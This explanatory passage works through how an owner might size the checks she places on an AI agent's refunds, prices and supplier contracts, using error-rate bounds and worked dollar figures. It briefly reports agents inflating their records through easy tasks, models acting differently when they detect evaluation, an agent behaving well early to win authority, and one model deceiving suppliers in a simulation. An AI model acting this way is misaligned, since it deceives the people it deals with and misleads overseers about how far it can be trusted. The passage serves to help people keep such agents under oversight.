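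The owner can set the pace with the ask-or-assume rule, applied to checks instead of questions. She does not know the chance of a mistake, but after *n* decisions in a row without one, she can be about 95% confident that it is below 3/*n*. If a check costs *c*, she can leave a decision unchecked when the possible loss *L* satisfies

(3/*n*) × *L* < *c*, or *L* < *cn*/3.

Suppose she values her time at $40 an hour, so that a three-minute check costs her $2.

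| Correct decisions in a row | Error rate probably below | Largest loss to leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $20 |
| 300 | 1% | $200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $2,000 |

The limit rises in proportion to the length of the record. One error among the 300 decisions would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6% and lower the limit from $200 to roughly $125. The rule is cautious because it uses the highest error rate that fits the record reasonably well. It also requires her to have checked all 300 decisions, so a new agent takes more of her time at first.

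This works for refunds and prices, which the agent handles by the hundred, but not for supplier contracts. If a bad contract could cost $20,000 and reading one takes 45 minutes of her time, worth $30, she would need 3 × 20,000/30 = 2,000 good contracts before she could stop reading them, which would take 250 years at eight contracts a year.

Success at small jobs is not enough evidence for giving an agent more discretion. An agent might earn $10 on 999 out of 1,000 decisions and lose $20,000 on the other. It would lose about $10 per decision on average, but there is a 74% chance that its first 300 decisions would all make money, and anyone who judged it by that record would give it more authority.

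Small decisions may also differ in kind from large ones. An agent that handles refunds well has shown that it can read a complaint and a receipt, but this is little evidence that it can judge a two-year contract. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that agents can inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. It also cites studies in which models behaved differently when they detected that they were being evaluated. Fudenberg and Liang point out that early delegation gives the user information about an AI's alignment. But an agent that wanted more authority later would have a reason to behave well at first.

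A record can also go out of date when the developer replaces the model behind an agent. Claude Opus 5, for example, deceived suppliers in simulated vending businesses, although Andon Labs had found no deception by the earlier Opus 4.8. After such a change, the owner should go back to tighter limits until the new model has its own record.

Disasters are too rare to count, so she can learn more about large decisions by counting the corrections she makes to the agent's drafts. If she has to change an important term in three of the first eight contracts, the agent is not ready to sign them. She can also make the possible loss smaller. A three-month contract with a right to cancel might put $1,000 at risk instead of $20,000, which cuts the required record from 2,000 contracts to 100.

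Even then, the owner has little reason to hurry. A competitor whose agent signs contracts alone may close some deals sooner, but she spends only six hours a year reading eight contracts.
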